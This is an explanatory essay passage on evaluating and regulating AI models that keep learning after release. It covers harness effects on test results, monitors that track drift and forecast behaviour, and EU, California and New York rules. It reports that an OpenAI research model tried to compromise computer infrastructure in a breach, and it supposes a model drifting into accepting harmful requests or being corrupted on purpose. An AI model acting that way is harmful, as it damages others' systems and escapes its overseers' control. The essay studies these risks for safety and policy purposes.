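Testers and users may encounter very different behavior even if the model's weights stay fixed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the same set of security tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt.

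For example, if a model tried to compromise infrastructure in 200 of 1,000 runs without these additions, a hundredfold drop would leave two. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates in its summary, and the word "can" suggests that the reduction was not always this large. The comparison also covers only one type of task, and OpenAI designed it after learning how the model had misbehaved, so it does not show that ChatGPT's harness makes every kind of misconduct a hundred times rarer.

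Still, the result suggests that testing a model without its usual harness can greatly overstate the product's danger. OpenAI's products also have classifiers for unsafe content and a system that automatically reviews an agent's actions. When OpenAI ran the review system on some of the records from the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

But the agents in the July test had none of these protections. If OpenAI had tested only the finished product, the results could have been reassuring even though the same weights were dangerous on its research computers. Customers who build their own software on a model may also have less protection than ChatGPT users, because they write their own instructions and often supply their own harness.

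Testers need at least two results, one from the model without safeguards and one from the complete product. The first indicates what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone left them out, and the second is a better guide to ordinary use. A report that gives only one result should specify which it is.

### Limits on drift and records of updates

Barez proposes several ways to keep test results useful for a model that continues to learn, but says none of them is "fully developed". One is to limit how far a model may drift from the version that testers approved, and to require new tests if it drifts further.

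Because the approved version stays the same, such a limit could catch a slow decline like the one in Kongsilp's shopping simulations. Suppose CodeBot initially refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that share by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 harmful requests cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than 2 points, so it would miss the drop from one update but detect the total decline after about 20 updates, or roughly four days.

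The difficulty is deciding what to measure. A limit on refusals would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery. Measuring changes in the weights would avoid choosing particular behaviors, but small changes can have large effects, as the *In-Cell Learning* experiments showed.

Barez also suggests that developers log what a model learns from its users. A log could help investigators find out why CodeBot began to accept harmful requests and which updates to undo. But the log would not prevent the change unless someone examined it in time. Cursor collects far more data than people could read between updates, so software would have to do most of the checking.

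Developers could also put safe behavior in a part of the model that stays fixed while the rest keeps learning. But Barez writes that current models have no barrier between the weights responsible for safety and those responsible for ability. Researchers could instead monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals. If they had identified 50 patterns of activity involved in refusals, they could check them after every update rather than test thousands of requests. This might reveal damage before the model's behavior changed, but Barez says researchers lack mature methods for following such mechanisms as a model learns.

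### Testing the paths that behavior can take

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testers should study how a system's behavior could develop, not just how it behaves at release. Ideally, they would test it after every change. That may be possible when all users share one model, as they do with Cursor's, but it is impractical when a system adapts to each user separately through its memory or weights. If CodeBot had a million users and one set of tests cost $10, testing every user's version once would cost $10 million.

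One proposal is to test, before release, a sample of the ways a system might change through use. Testers would run many copies of the system through long simulated periods of use, some with ordinary users and some with people trying to corrupt it. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and behavior. Switching off learning matters because a system that learns from its tests could become better at passing them without becoming safer.

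The testers would then train a monitor on these records. After release, the monitor would use a system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how its behavior would change. For example, it might warn that a customer's CodeBot was likely to start accepting harmful requests within a month, in time to pause its learning or restore an earlier state.

Such predictions could fail if small differences grow over time, as they do in weather forecasting. If the difference between a simulated history and a real one doubled every ten sessions, it would be about 1,000 times as large after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only about 33 sessions.

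A system might also have several stable patterns of behavior, some of which the simulations never reach. If one user in 10,000 has a history that makes CodeBot dangerous, 1,000 simulations that perfectly represented its users would still have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. With a million users, about 100 people would have a dangerous CodeBot. An attacker could also create such a history on purpose.

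In Kongsilp's simulations, some runs with the same judge collapsed after the first night and others did not. This is limited evidence that similar starts can lead to very different results.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to avoid these obstacles by designing systems whose behavior is easier to predict. A system could stop adapting after a certain amount of experience, or pause automatically when the monitor's forecasts became unreliable. They recommend trying the approach now on systems with memory. They do not test the proposal in their paper, and they acknowledge that developers would be free to ignore it.

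### What the EU counts as one model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life cycle as starting with the main pretraining run and including all later development by the same company, before and after release.

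CodeBot would therefore remain one legal model from the winter through June, even if its weights changed every five hours. Calling it the same model would be true by definition, but an old test report could still be inaccurate. The Commission so interprets the law as requiring companies to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life cycle. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training begins.

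These duties depend on the model reaching the market, because the law's definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that EU rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blames for most of the attack. That seems plausible, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model.

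In the Commission's view, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the model supports processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. CodeBot's work on the billing system might qualify if the company has European customers, because billing is essential to selling a service. Its work on its own training code looks more like development, so the same model could fall under the rules for one task but not for the other. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

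The Commission has a different rule for changes made by another company, which normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If CodeBot took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a customer could use almost 10²⁵ operations to retrain it without exceeding the threshold. The threshold is meant to identify large changes in ability or risk, but removing a model's refusals can take far less computing power than making it more capable.

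The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin a year later, and companies have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

### When the EU code requires new tests

Companies can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may choose other ways to comply.

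A company that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. It must also run lighter tests at other points, which it can define by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. It may continue developing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. These provisions could require CodeBot's developer to run some tests before its engineers began using CodeBot in March.

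After release, the company must update its report to the EU if it has reason to think a change has seriously weakened its case that the model is safe. Further training, new tools and different uses can have this effect. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and behavior have not changed.

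This works well for occasional updates like those to GPT-4o, but it is less clear how it would apply to a model that learns continuously. A five-hour cycle could produce about 880 checkpoints in six months, and each change might be too small to require a new assessment even if the changes together made the model dangerous. Lawyers could also dispute whether an automatic update is a "deliberate change" when the company chose the learning system but not what it learned.

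The code deals better with differences between a model and a product. Companies must consider the software that is likely to surround the model, and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. They must also generally give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company that followed these rules would be less likely to assume that a model's weights are safe because a product built on them, such as ChatGPT, is safe.

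### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

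Internal use is not deployment under this definition, but SB 53 covers it separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. These requirements apply even to models that a company never releases, but a quarterly summary could arrive long after CodeBot had finished its work on the billing system.

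New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly, to include a company's own use of a model except for training and evaluation. Like California's law, the amended act links public reports to new or substantially modified models and handles internal use separately.

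These rules depend on different parts of the boundary:

| Rule | Claim it relies on | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU exclusion of research models | containment and no early work | a model that never reaches the market can cause harm without falling under the rules |
| EU code's assessment before deliberate changes | frozen weights between those changes | many small updates may avoid a full assessment |
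| Public reports in California and New York | same model, until a substantial modification | the report describes an older version |
| Internal-use summaries in California and New York | none of the four | the summaries still apply, but may arrive after the harm |

Continual learning would also make it harder to decide which models the rules should cover. Wilf-Townsend points out that the computing power used to train a model is a less reliable guide to its abilities if it keeps gaining new ones in use. If every user's copy learned separately, regulators could face at least as many models as users. They could monitor each copy, but that might mean monitoring what people say to it. They could instead restrict how developers let models learn, which would protect privacy better but might prevent useful learning.
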